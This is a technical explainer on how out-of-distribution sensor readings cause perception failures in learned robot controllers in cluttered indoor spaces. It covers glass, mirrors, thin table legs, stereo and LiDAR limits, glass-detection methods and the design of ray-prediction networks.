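# Out-of-distribution sensor readings and perception failures in learned robot controllers in cluttered indoor spaces

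## What is an out-of-distribution sensor reading?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) sensor reading is one so unlike a neural network's training data that the network's accuracy on that data is a poor guide to its accuracy on the reading. Many mobile robots steer by neural networks that engineers train on large sets of examples, most of them from computer simulation, and then run in real buildings. OOD readings matter most in clutter, where many obstacles stand close together, gaps are not much wider than the robot, and objects often hide one another. There, the network may classify a table leg as free floor, causing the robot to walk into it.

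### From sensor to motors

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which each step from camera to motor is easy to see. The robot is a Unitree Go1, a four-legged machine of about 12 kg that reached 3.1 m/s in tests. Its depth camera sends images to a perception network, a neural network that turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. This network reduces each image to 11 ray distances, each of which is the distance from the robot to the first obstacle in one fixed direction. The directions are spaced 9° apart horizontally, from 45° on one side to 45° on the other. A second network, the policy, takes these distances, the goal position and the state of the robot's joints, and outputs target angles for 12 joints. A simple controller turns the target angles into motor torques.

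A range-prediction network is a perception network that outputs a set of ray distances. The design is still in use. *FutureRay* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 11-ray output for compatibility and adds a second output of 90 rays for planning.

A depth camera produces an image in which every pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. Some of these cameras compare the views from two lenses, some project a pattern of light and measure its distortion, and some time how long light takes to return. A LiDAR, or laser scanner, sends laser beams in many directions and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. These measurements form a cloud of points, often covering the full circle around the robot. In *REASAN*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2025) fed such scans to a network that predicts 180 rays over 360°.

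The policy learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions and receives rewards and penalties, and the training algorithm shifts it towards actions that earn more. This takes a very large number of trials and many crashes, so it happens in simulation. He and colleagues ran 1,280 simulated environments in parallel, each with up to eight cylinders of 40 cm radius. They rewarded speed and arrival, and subtracted 100 points for a collision.

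The perception network learns by supervised training. Each training example pairs an input with the correct answer, and the algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its output and that answer. Correct answers are easy to produce because a simulator can render a depth image and compute the exact ray distances for the same scene. For this step, He and colleagues replaced the cylinders with objects of various shapes. They also blurred the images, erased patches and added noise to make them more like real ones.

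The two networks therefore have different training data, so a scene can be out-of-distribution for one but not the other. The policy was trained on true ray distances from the simulator, with some random noise, and never on camera images.

### Two ways a room can differ from the training data

The sensor readings x in the training set follow a training distribution p_train(x), and the readings in the room where the robot works follow a deployment distribution p_deploy(x). Distribution shift is any difference between training and deployment in how readings x and true distances y occur together. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) separates two cases.

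In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x), the relation between reading and truth, stays the same. New furniture and new noise both cause this kind of shift. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists what simulators typically leave out. Simulated depth cameras often lack depth shadows and interference from ambient light. Simulated LiDARs poorly reproduce the effects of surface material and beam angle. Many simulators add noise of a fixed size, while a real depth camera's noise varies with range and leaves structured holes at the edges of objects. These omissions are part of the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between simulated training data and what the robot senses and does in the world.

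A concept shift changes p(y | x). Suppose a glass door stands 1 m ahead and the camera measures the distance to the wall behind it, 4 m away. In the simulator, where every surface was opaque, that reading always meant 4 m of free floor. Here the correct answer is 1 m. The reading may be ordinary, with a high value of p_train(x), so comparing it with the training images would reveal nothing unusual. Sinha and colleagues note that methods for estimating a network's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs generally cover only covariate shifts, which is a serious limitation for a robot in an office full of glass.

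Research on object recognition uses a different split. In *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift, in which objects belong to categories absent from the training data. This distinction suits range prediction poorly, because a chair of an unknown type still has a distance, and the network may well predict it correctly. They also observe that real 3D scans are sparse and incomplete, which makes it hard to draw a clear line between familiar and unfamiliar scans. This observation applies better to range prediction.

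### Why a low test error in simulation is not enough

Developers usually hold back part of the simulated data and measure the network's error on it. The test error and the error in the room are both averages, but over different things:

test error = ∫ e_train(x) p_train(x) dx

error in the room = ∫ e_deploy(x) p_deploy(x) dx

Here e(x) is the average error on reading x. If p_train(x) is zero for some reading, even a large error on that reading has no effect on the first integral. Under a concept shift, e(x) also changes because the correct answer has changed. The first integral therefore does not bound the second without an assumption about how far the two distributions can differ.

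Averages also hide rare errors inside the training distribution. The network that He and colleagues chose had a mean squared error of 0.032 on their test set, measured on the logarithm of distance. That is a typical error of about 0.18, or roughly 20% of the distance if the logarithm is natural. If the network places a table leg at 4 m when it is at 1 m, the squared log error on that ray is about 1.9. If this happens on one ray in every 11,000 (one ray in a thousand images), the test error rises by about half a percent, which nobody would notice, but a single such ray can be enough to cause a collision.

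*The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) warns that a summary statistic can indicate that a dataset is solved when the problem is not. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) cites a study of robot arms in which the version of a policy with the lowest validation error performed significantly worse than the version that succeeded most often in actual runs. That study concerned policies, not range prediction, but in both cases the robot's success depends on a few critical moments that have little effect on the average error.

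Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the drop in a policy's results between simulation and the real world. They point out that a robust policy can transfer well even if its simulator is imperfect. A robot that He and colleagues trained entirely in simulation succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each of three real test sites. These runs are good evidence that the system works, but with only ten per site, they provide very weak evidence about rare failures.

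### Where the fault can lie

When a robot hits something, the fault may lie at any of three levels. In a sensor-level failure, the raw reading is wrong. In a network-level failure, the reading is usable but the network's output is wrong. In a policy-level failure, the network's output is right but the policy handles it badly.

In this example, a robot with 11 rays approaches a desk with thin legs. One leg is 1.0 m straight ahead, two others are to the right, and the fourth is hidden behind the first. The desktop is higher than the robot's back, and the room ends at a flat wall 4 m ahead. The numbers below are invented, but the geometry is consistent.

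| Ray distance in metres | −45° | −36° | −27° | −18° | −9° | 0° | 9° | 18° | 27° | 36° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Output, sensor-level failure | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Output, network-level failure | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
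| Output, policy-level failure | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 5.7 |

In the second row, the camera returned the depth of the wall where the legs are, and the network correctly reported a wall. In the third row, the depth image contains three narrow strips at the right depths, but the network blended them with the background. The network could also have missed the strips entirely, which would have made the two rows identical. Telling a sensor-level failure from a network-level one therefore requires looking at the raw depth image as well as the 11 numbers.

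In the last row, perception is perfect but the robot still walks into the leg, because the correct list of distances is itself out of distribution for the policy. A cylinder of 40 cm radius, 1 m ahead, shortens at least three neighbouring rays. A policy trained only among such cylinders has almost never received a reading in which a single short ray has long ones on both sides and the goal beyond it, so its response to that pattern is unpredictable.

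He and colleagues saw something similar on their robot. Their simulated world contained no walls, and under an early version of the policy the robot sometimes trembled near them. They fixed this by replacing some of the long ray distances with random shorter ones during the policy's training. Since changing the training was enough, the fault seems to have been in the policy.

Another of their cases is harder to classify. The full system's one collision in a dim corridor involved objects that, by their account, the ray-prediction network did not detect because of the poor light. But their camera computes depth by comparing two ordinary images, and darkness can spoil that comparison before the network receives any input. Without the depth image from that moment, it is unclear whether the sensor or the network failed.

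### Hidden obstacles and phantom obstacles

A false-safe error is an output that indicates free space where there is an obstacle, or places an obstacle too far away. The second and third rows of the table each contain three false-safe errors. A false-unsafe error is an output that indicates an obstacle where there is none, or places one too near. For example, an output of 1.2 m on the −18° ray would be a false-unsafe error.

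The price of a false-safe error is a collision. Zang and colleagues' planner makes the link explicit, because it limits speed by a formula that assumes a reaction time t followed by constant braking a:

v = −at + √((at)² + 2ad)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle minus 0.47 m for the robot's body and a safety margin, t is 0.18 s and a is 2 m/s². If the leg is correctly measured at 1.0 m, the formula allows 1.1 m/s. If it is wrongly measured at 4.0 m, the formula allows 3.4 m/s, so the planner's normal top speed of 1.9 m/s applies instead. The robot needs 1.24 m to stop from that speed. If the error clears up only when the leg is 1.0 m away, there is 0.65 m between the leg and the robot's body, and by the same model the robot hits the leg at about 1.5 m/s.

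False-unsafe errors mostly make the robot slow down, take a detour or avoid a gap it would fit through, and in clutter it may never reach its goal. A robot can therefore have a low collision rate and still fail to finish its task. In Zang and colleagues' comparison over 60 simulated scenes, CrowdSurfer collided in only 3.3% of them but completed none. They had moved it to a robot it was not designed for, so the result is weak evidence about the method itself. Phantom obstacles can also cause collisions. Yuan and colleagues found that abrupt avoidance manoeuvres raise the risk of hitting something, particularly behind the robot, and they penalised needless ones in training.

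Both groups treat false-safe errors as the worse kind. Yuan and colleagues' training loss counts an overestimated distance twice as heavily as an underestimated one. Zang and colleagues use a factor of three for obstacles nearer than 1.2 m. This weighting leads to fewer hidden obstacles but more phantom ones, and it can only shape a network's behaviour on readings that resemble the training data.

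### How the robot's actions change what it sees

The distribution p_deploy(x) depends on the robot as well as the room, because each motion command determines where the next reading comes from. The robot's own actions therefore change the distribution of readings, an effect called closed-loop shift.

He et al. collected their training images by running their policy in simulation, and that policy steers around obstacles. Images taken from 20 cm in front of a table leg, with the robot heading straight for it, must be scarce in such a dataset. But a robot gets this view after failing to detect the leg from 1 m away. One error therefore leads to a rarer view, on which the next error is more likely. Yuan et al. gathered scans while the robot followed random velocity commands rather than its goal-seeking policy, so that the policy's behaviour would not bias the data.

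Errors also come in runs, because whatever makes a network miss an object in one image is still there in the next, nearly identical image. A camera at 30 images per second takes ten such images in a third of a second, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 67 cm. If a network misses a table leg in 10% of images, the probability of ten misses in a row would be one in ten billion if the misses were independent, but the similarity between images makes such a run far more likely. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, also notes that for robot arms, checks on single inputs and outputs do not fully capture failures that build up from many correlated errors.

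The loop can also help, because a leg takes up more of the image as the robot approaches, so a network that missed it at 3 m may detect it at 1.5 m. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a robot could use its control over what it sees, for instance by avoiding aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data.

### Unusual readings that do no harm

OOD has no generally agreed definition, as Sinha and colleagues admit. Much of the difficulty is that "unlike the training data" has no natural threshold. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an image classifier that is right 94% of the time on normal pictures. When the pictures were brightened in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is not obvious which step made the pictures OOD, and the classifier still got some of them right after the last one.

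They propose asking instead whether the model is correct on this input. The inputs on which it is correct form its scope, and everything else is out of model scope. For ray distances, being correct would have to mean having an error below some tolerance. An out-of-distribution input can be in scope, since the network may still produce 11 accurate distances for a wastebasket of a shape that was absent from training. A typical chair can be out of scope if the network gets one of the distances wrong. Scope is also specific to one network, and retraining will probably change which inputs it gets right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a 2026 paper on aircraft, uses nearly the same term more narrowly, for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the network's prediction relies. Such an input can look valid and still yield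 a confident number.

Whether an error matters also depends on the task. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, for which overlooking a distant, unfamiliar bird is less serious than overlooking a nearby tree. For the robot at the desk, reading 5.0 m instead of 5.7 m on the outermost ray changes nothing, and missing the leg straight ahead matters far less at 0.3 m/s than at 3 m/s.

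## Which indoor surfaces and objects mislead range sensors?

Range sensors measure distance with light, and a surface that does not send the light back as expected produces a wrong reading or none. Blank walls, black cabinets, mirrors, glass doors and chair legs each cause these sensor-level failures in some range sensors.

A missing laser scanner reading is ambiguous because it can mean either that nothing is within range or that a surface has absorbed or deflected the pulse. If the robot's software treats missing values as free space, it makes a false-safe error at every undetected surface. Treating them as obstacles instead causes false-unsafe errors, and the robot may fail to cross a large, empty hall.

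### Blank walls and dim light

A stereo camera looks for the same patch of the scene in the views from its two lenses. Nearer patches shift more between the views:

distance = f × B / shift

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. With f = 400 pixels and B = 5 cm, a chair 1 m away shifts by 20 pixels and one 4 m away by 5 pixels. A quarter-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 1 cm at 1 m, but by 20 cm at 4 m.

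Every patch of a blank white wall looks the same, so many shifts between the camera's two images fit equally well. In dim light, image noise hides what texture there is, which may explain why He and colleagues' robot collided in a dim corridor. The camera's software either rejects the match and leaves a hole in the depth image, or accepts a wrong one. If the accepted shift is too small, the wall appears too far away (false-safe), and if it is too large, a phantom obstacle appears in front of the wall (false-unsafe).

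Active stereo cameras project a pattern of light onto the scene, which supplies texture on blank walls and in the dark. The pattern does not help with glass, because most of the light does not return from the pane.

### Dark surfaces and shallow angles

Time-of-flight cameras and LiDARs, which time the returning light, register a surface only if enough light comes back. For a matte surface, the returned power is roughly proportional to

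ρ cos θ / d²

where ρ is the fraction of light the surface reflects, d is its distance, and θ is the angle of incidence, measured from the line perpendicular to the surface. The greatest distance at which the sensor can detect the surface is therefore proportional to √(ρ cos θ). If a scanner detects a white wall (ρ = 0.8) at up to 20 m, it loses a black cabinet (ρ = 0.05) beyond 5 m, and beyond about 2 m if the beam strikes the cabinet at 80°. The result is a gap in the data, which usually closes as the robot approaches.

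Visible colour is a poor guide to ρ, because these lasers are mostly infrared. Koch et al. (2017) scanned white, red, yellow, blue and green paper at 905 nm and found no significant differences between the colours. Faint returns also cause problems in later processing. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) points out that an indoor floor can return little light because the beams strike it at a shallow angle, and that filters designed to remove faint points caused by bad weather do not account for this.

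### Thin objects and blind spots

One example is a scanner with beams 1° apart facing a vertical tube 3 cm thick, about as thick as a table leg. The tube's angular width is 2 arcsin(1.5 cm / d), where d is the distance from the scanner to the tube's centre.

| Distance | Gap between neighbouring beams | Angular width of the tube | Beams that hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.7 cm | 1.72° | 2 (72% of positions) or 1 (28%) |
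| 3 m | 5.2 cm | 0.57° | 1 (57% of positions) or 0 (43%) |

At 3 m, the scanner misses the tube from more than two out of five positions, and a robot standing still in one of those positions misses it in every scan. Beams 0.25° apart would hit the tube two or three times. Vertical spacing is often wider. The Velodyne VLP-16, a common 3D LiDAR, has 16 rows of beams spread over 30°, or one every 2°, so a horizontal bar 3 cm thick at 3 m has a 29% chance of crossing one of them.

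A single point on a chair leg also looks like noise, and Koch et al.'s mirror detector starts by deleting sparse points. A laser beam has some width, so part of it can hit the leg while the rest hits the wall behind. The scanner may then report the distance to the wall, or a distance somewhere in between. All of these are false-safe errors.

Chrome chair and table legs are both thin and shiny. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans through Plane Optimization* (Li, Zhao and Schwertfeger, 2024) presents a method for windows and mirrors, but leaves out metal furniture legs because they are hard to detect and have no flat surface to fit.

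Range sensors do not detect objects outside their field of view. If a depth camera with a 44° vertical field of view is mounted 30 cm above the floor and points straight ahead, the top of a 10 cm tall box leaves the image when the box is closer than about 50 cm. A chair beside the robot is also out of view until the robot turns towards it. These gaps are false-safe if the software treats unobserved space as free.

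### Mirrors and phantom rooms

A mirror redirects the beam. Suppose a mirror hangs 2 m ahead of the robot, and the beam bounces off it to a cabinet on the robot's side, 1.5 m from the mirror. The light travels 3.5 m each way, and the sensor calculates position as if the path were straight, so it places the cabinet 1.5 m behind the mirror. With enough beams, the readings form a phantom room there.

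Koch et al. ran three mapping programs on one recording made near a mirror and got phantom objects in the maps. In the programs that revise their maps as new scans arrive, the mirror itself tended to disappear as the robot passed it. The missing mirror is a false-safe error, because the map omits a real obstacle. Phantom furniture can be a false-unsafe error if the map places it on free floor in the room next door.

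### Why a LiDAR detects glass only near certain angles

Glass reflects about 8% of a laser beam and transmits nearly all the rest, according to Foster, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *VisAGGE*. The reflected part bounces off as it would from a mirror, so it returns to the scanner only if the beam meets the pane almost perpendicularly. Koch et al. describe the returned intensity with a formula from computer graphics:

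intensity ∝ cosⁿ θ

The exponent n is small for matte surfaces and very large for smooth ones. The intensity falls to half its peak at 60° when n = 1 and at 2.1° when n = 1,000.

The transmitted light continues to whatever is behind the pane, and some of it also returns to the scanner. Many scanners report only one distance per beam, which Foster and colleagues explain is approximately that of the brightest return, not the nearest. If V(θ) is the probability that the pane gives the brightest return, the scanner reports the distance to the pane with probability V(θ) and the distance to an opaque wall behind it with probability 1 − V(θ).

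In one experiment, a scanner 1 m from a pane detected it from a wide range of angles when nothing else was within about 20 m. With a wall 1 m behind the pane, the scanner almost always detected the pane within a range of about 2° and almost never outside it. Clutter behind a partition therefore makes the partition harder to detect.

At 1 m, a 2° angular window covers a strip of glass 3.5 cm wide. If the robot drives straight at the pane, this strip is directly ahead. If it approaches at 30° to the perpendicular, the strip is 30° to one side of its path, and the beams along the path measure the distance to the wall behind the glass.

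Combining many scans can erase glass that some of those scans detected. Robots often build an occupancy grid, a map of small cells that accumulates evidence on whether each cell is occupied. Every beam that passes through glass counts as evidence of free space, and such beams far outnumber those that detect the glass. In an atrium with glass walls, Foster and colleagues found that a standard grid kept only 13% of the glass and lost the shiny metal doors of the lift.

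Scanners that record two returns per beam can still miss a glass pane. Li, Zhao and Schwertfeger describe a beam with three returns: a weak one from the glass, a strong one from an object reflected in it, and a late one from an object behind it. A scanner that keeps only the strongest and last returns discards the one from the glass. In one of their data sets, 11% of 6.3 million points were reflections from windows or a mirror.

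Depth cameras have similar trouble with glass. Ordinary stereo cameras match the texture behind the pane, so they measure the distance to the background. A pane appears in a time-of-flight camera's image as an empty region, sometimes with one small, bright spot where the light reflected straight back.

### Marking glass with laser intensity and sound

Foster and colleagues changed the grid so that each cell stores the angles from which something is reliably visible, and they ignored readings from all other angles. In the same atrium, the resulting map kept 94% of the glass after a single pass. But the scanner must first pass through one of those angles, so the method does little to help a robot already heading for an unmapped glass door.

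*Glass Confidence Maps Building Based on Neural Networks Using Laser Range-finders*, by Jiang, Miyagusuku and colleagues, describes a neural network that estimates the probability that a surface is glass from the intensity, distance and angle of incidence of each laser reading. It does not need a perpendicular view of the surface. The researchers drove a wheeled robot along a corridor by remote control and processed the recording afterwards. The network correctly classified 83% of the glass cells and 98% of the others, with most of the errors near thin metal pillars. The method helps a robot work out its position, but the test did not measure whether it can find unknown glass, because the starting map already had the glass marked as occupied.

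Tibebu, Roche and colleagues (2021), in *LiDAR-Based Glass Detection for Improved Occupancy Grid Mapping*, detect glass by looking for unusually large variation in distance across 11 neighbouring points. They then use changes in distance and intensity to find the edges of the pane. They avoid relying on intensity peaks because vibration and uneven ground can spoil them. They report 96.2% accuracy from separate scans of glass walls in three experiments, but they did not test whether a robot could avoid the glass.

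*TOPGN* (Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) detects glass by sorting LiDAR points into three layers, one at the height of the scanner, one above and one below. A beam perpendicular to a vertical pane must be level, so glass produces a bright patch in the middle layer and almost nothing in the other two. The method then draws a line from this patch at right angles to the beam, extends it by the robot's radius on each side, and treats everything beyond it as blocked.

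On a moving Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, the method succeeded in 41 of 50 runs across five scenes with glass, mirrors and clear plastic. The same planner succeeded in 2 runs with an ordinary laser scan and in 8 with GDNet, a network that finds glass in colour images. Weerakoon and colleagues also prove that any path that avoids the lines also avoids every smooth transparent obstacle in range, assuming that the nearest point of each obstacle always gives a detectable return. The real robot still had some collisions, and it froze in a narrow passage when the line blocked the gap, so it may have trouble in cluttered rooms.

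A bright spot in a time-of-flight image can also reveal glass. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds the spot, reads its distance and fills the surrounding empty region with that distance. The method also uses an ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass as a solid surface, to help remove readings from objects behind the pane.

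When a 280 g quadrotor was carried straight towards a single pane, the method found 96% of the glass. That fell to 83% at an angle of 5°, and to 41% at 5° with objects behind the pane. In autonomous flight, it found 72% of the glass in a mock glass room and only 50% on a real building floor with glass on all sides. Stickers on the glass and objects within 10 cm of it prevented detection. The method was usually right when it reported glass, so most of its errors were false-safe, meaning that it missed glass that was there. The flights tested how well the method mapped glass, but not whether the robot could avoid it.

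### Marking glass with images

Segmentation networks label each pixel of a colour image as glass or not glass, using cues that distance readings lack, such as frames, reflections and the surrounding architecture. Depth cameras often provide a colour image (RGB) along with the depth (together, RGB-D), so giving the network both seems natural.

*RGB versus Early-Fusion RGB-D Glass Segmentation* (Amasiatu and Ameen, 2026) tested whether adding raw depth to colour images helps a small network find glass. Two versions of the network were trained on the same 2,040 images, one with the three colour channels and one with depth as a fourth. On 609 test images, the colour-only network found 83.8% of the glass pixels and the RGB-D network found 80.8%. The RGB-D network was slightly more precise, with 83.7% of its glass labels correct, compared with 82.4% for the colour-only network.

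The colour-only and RGB-D networks were then tested on a moving Pioneer P3-DX, a wheeled robot that stopped when detected glass filled a set share of the middle third of the image. The colour-only network triggered the stop in 5 of 5 runs towards glass, and the RGB-D network in 3 of 5. A separate distance-based stop ended the other two runs before contact. Neither network reacted in the ten runs without glass.

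These differences are small. Amasiatu and Ameen used only one random seed, and the RGB-D network had scored higher on the validation images. Both of its missed stops came at strict thresholds, with one run at each. The study does not establish that colour alone is better, but it gives no reason to add raw depth in this simple way. Raw depth may not help because, at a pane, the depth channel contains either a hole or the distance to the background.

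Segmentation gives the outline of a glass pane but not its distance. One solution, used in *Glass Recognition and Map Optimization Method for Mobile Robot* (2023), is to interpolate between the depths at the boundary of the glass and add the result to the robot's map. The experiments included a real mobile robot, but the map update ran offline.

Another solution is a depth prior, an estimate of the scene's shape that a large network produces from the colour image alone. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation*, use Depth Anything 3, which often reconstructs a pane as a flat surface but does not give distances in metres. They convert its output P with

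D = s × P + t

and choose s and t to match the camera's raw depth. A fit to all pixels would include the false depths behind the glass. They therefore divide the image into squares, fit s and t to a few random pixels within one square at a time, and keep the pair that agrees best with the raw depth over the whole image. Since most of an image is usually opaque, the best pair normally fits the opaque surfaces.

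The method was tested on 917 indoor images. On the 316 with the worst raw depth, the average error was 17% of the true distance, compared with 32% for a fit to all pixels. These averages cover the whole image, so they do not give the error on the glass itself. The method fails when the depth prior gives the depth of the scene behind the glass, or when a pane with false depths fills most of the image. The second case is a concern for navigation because a glass door fills more of the image as the robot gets closer.

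Zheng and colleagues recorded two lobbies with an iPhone rather than a driving robot, and planned paths on a map of one lobby. The path went through the glass doors when planned with raw depth, but around them with corrected depth.

*GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines segmentation with LiDAR. Its map must mark glass as occupied, to rule out false-safe errors, and leave free space free, to rule out false-unsafe errors. The method uses LiDAR points on a pane's frame to propose planes for the glass, but pairing the wrong posts can produce a plane that slants across open floor. It therefore checks each candidate plane's direction against the image, without using depth readings. The pane's horizontal edge in the image and the camera centre define a viewing plane with normal n. The real edge lies in that viewing plane and is level, so its direction is n × g, where g is the direction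 of gravity. The method rejects a candidate if its direction differs from n × g by more than a tolerance of 5° to 30°, depending on the pane's length.

They recorded 2.1 km of driving in nine scenes and replayed the data through each method. With an ordinary camera view, their method detected 82% of the glass at some point, while the method of Zheng and colleagues detected 44%. Their maps contained 17 falsely occupied cells per frame, compared with 85 for Zheng and colleagues. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the latter method, which is designed for a dense depth image but received LiDAR points.

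The cells in these results are also 1 m wide, which is wider than many of the gaps in a cluttered room. With 0.5 m cells, the current map included only 70% of the glass within 2 m, compared with 84% with 1 m cells. Each frame takes 0.74 s to process, and a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 0.74 m in that time. The recordings come from a moving robot, but Guo and colleagues did not measure how often it avoided glass.

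Polarisation cameras can measure the pane more directly. Light reflected from glass is polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate mainly in one direction, and this shows how the surface is tilted. In *Mapping in Indoor Environments Including Transparent Objects*, Ogihara, Higuchi and colleagues combine a stereo polarisation camera with a projector that lights only the surroundings of the glass. From 2 m directly in front of the glass, their average error was 9 cm, compared with 1.37 m for an existing polarisation network. At 3 m and 45°, their error was 57 cm, no better than that network's. They moved the equipment on a cart by hand and stopped for each measurement, so the method is far from ready for a walking robot.

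### What an ideal simulator leaves out

A simulator that casts ideal rays returns the correct distance to glass doors, mirrors, and both black and white cabinets, so it reproduces none of the material effects described above unless someone adds them. He and colleagues erased patches of the depth image, which imitates missing values but not the sharp, consistent view of a room that a sensor can record through a glass pane.

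A simple model of glass would be easy to add to the simulator: a ray that hits the pane outside the 2° window continues to the next surface, but the correct answer is still the distance to the pane. However, a frameless glass door and an open doorway can then produce identical readings with different correct answers. If 10% of those readings come from glass at 1 m and 90% from open doorways with a wall at 4 m, a network trained to minimise the squared error in distance will output the average, 3.7 m, for both. To tell them apart, the network needs another input, such as laser intensity or a colour image, which the simulator must also model realistically.

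## How do networks predict distances from depth images, and what do they miss?

A range-prediction network condenses a depth image into a short list of distances. The list can omit an obstacle that the camera recorded correctly, and the policy then steers as if the obstacle were not there.

Later designs such as FutureRay follow the same pattern as the ray-prediction network in He et al.'s Agile But Safe (ABS) system. The idea of giving a robot's policy a few numbers about its surroundings instead of an image is slightly older, and He et al. credit earlier work on legged robots by Hoeller et al. and Acero et al.

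### From 14,400 pixels to 11 distances

The ABS software shrinks each depth image to 160 × 90 pixels, takes the logarithm of every depth, and passes the result to ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network with 18 layers. In its standard form, ResNet-18 halves the image's width and height five times, leaving a 5 × 3 grid with 512 numbers at each position. The network averages each number over the grid, and a final layer turns the 512 averages into the logarithms of 11 ray distances.

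The network also has to learn some geometry. A depth image usually stores distance along the camera's axis, so a flat wall 4 m ahead has a depth of 4 m at every pixel, but the wall is 5.7 m away along a ray at 45°.

He and colleagues trained the network on 250,000 simulated images with known distances. The training algorithm minimises the mean squared error between the predicted distances r̂ and the true distances r:

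loss = average of (log r̂ − log r)²

To save computing time, the researchers calculated the true distances with a formula that works only for simple shapes such as cylinders. The training images could therefore include only objects that such shapes approximate well, which limits how much the images can resemble a furnished room.

### Why the policy receives distances instead of images

He and colleagues give four reasons for giving the policy a short list of distances instead of the camera image. Only the ray-prediction network has to handle noisy images. People can read and check the list. The policy learns more easily from 11 numbers than from thousands of pixels. A simulator can compute ray distances much faster than render images.

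After a collision, the list also helps to separate policy-level failures from the other two kinds.

Robots can learn to avoid obstacles without such a list of distances. Lu and Tian (2026), in *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner*, describe a drone whose network converts a depth image and the drone's motion directly into candidate flight paths, so there is no list to inspect if the drone hits something. They also trained the network to predict the free space around each path, but this helped only slightly because the training already used exact distances to obstacles.

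### What the logarithm does

He et al. compute the network's error from the logarithms of the predicted and true distances, so that errors on close obstacles count more. With natural logarithms, overestimating the distance by 10 cm adds 0.033 to the squared error if the obstacle is 0.5 m away, about 85 times the 0.0004 it adds at 5 m.

A drawback of the logarithm is that the loss penalises underestimates of distance more heavily than overestimates of the same size. If an obstacle is 1 m away, an output of 0.5 m (a false-unsafe error) has a squared log error of 0.48, three times the 0.16 for an output of 1.5 m (a false-safe error).

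Sometimes the image does not contain enough information to determine the correct distance. Near the edge of a table leg, for example, a tiny change in direction moves a ray from the leg to the wall behind it. If the ray is equally likely to hit a leg at 1 m or a wall at 4 m, the output with the lowest expected loss is 2 m, where there is no object. This is a false-safe error whenever the ray hits the leg, which is half of the time.

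### Table legs that fall between pixels or rays

Shrinking a depth image before it enters the network can remove thin objects. Zang and colleagues, who built FutureRay, use images of the same size with a 102° field of view. In the middle of such an image, a table leg 3 cm thick is about two pixels wide at 1 m and two-thirds of a pixel wide at 3 m. Depending on how the software shrinks the image, a leg narrower than a pixel may vanish or blend with the wall behind it, giving a depth between the two.

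A thin object can also be missed because it stands between two of the 11 rays. Suppose the robot walks straight ahead and a 3 cm leg stands 8 cm to the right of its centre line, close enough to hit its body. The ray at 0° passes to the left of the leg during the whole approach, and the ray at 9° passes to the right of it until the leg is 60 cm ahead. Until then, all 11 distances can be accurate even though none of them is the distance to the leg. At 2 m/s the robot covers 60 cm in 0.3 s, and it has even less time before it hits the leg, because the rays start at its base and part of the 60 cm lies inside its body.

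The cylinders used in training never caused this problem at close range. Each had a radius of 40 cm, so at least one ray always hit any cylinder less than 5.1 m in front of the robot. Training therefore gave the policy no incentive to account for the gaps between rays.

If the depth image contains the leg but the network's list of distances does not, the failure is at the network level. More training cannot fix it, because the leg falls between rays and even the correct output omits it. Adding rays can fix it. FutureRay's second output has 90 rays about 1° apart, so a 3 cm leg within 1.7 m always touches at least one.

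### Preparing the network for real images

He and colleagues varied the obstacles' shapes and altered the images by blurring them, erasing parts of them and adding noise. They also mirrored images from left to right, reversing the list of correct distances to match, which gives the network more layouts to learn from. On the real robot, software fills in missing depths before the image reaches the network. This step, called hole filling, makes the real images look more like the simulator's, which have no missing depths.

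They then measured how much some of these choices mattered. The table converts each test error into a typical factor by which a predicted distance is too long or too short. The factor depends on the base of the logarithm, which He and colleagues do not state. Zang and colleagues use base 2 in their version.

| Network | Test error | Typical factor, natural log | Typical factor, base 2 | Time per image |
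|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, as used on the robot | 0.0324 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 9 ms |
| ResNet-18 without augmentation | 0.0339 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 9 ms |
| ResNet-18 without pretraining | 0.0353 | 1.21 | 1.14 | 9 ms |
| ResNet-34 | 0.0308 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 14 ms |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.0339 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 15 ms |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0363 | 1.21 | 1.14 | 19 ms |

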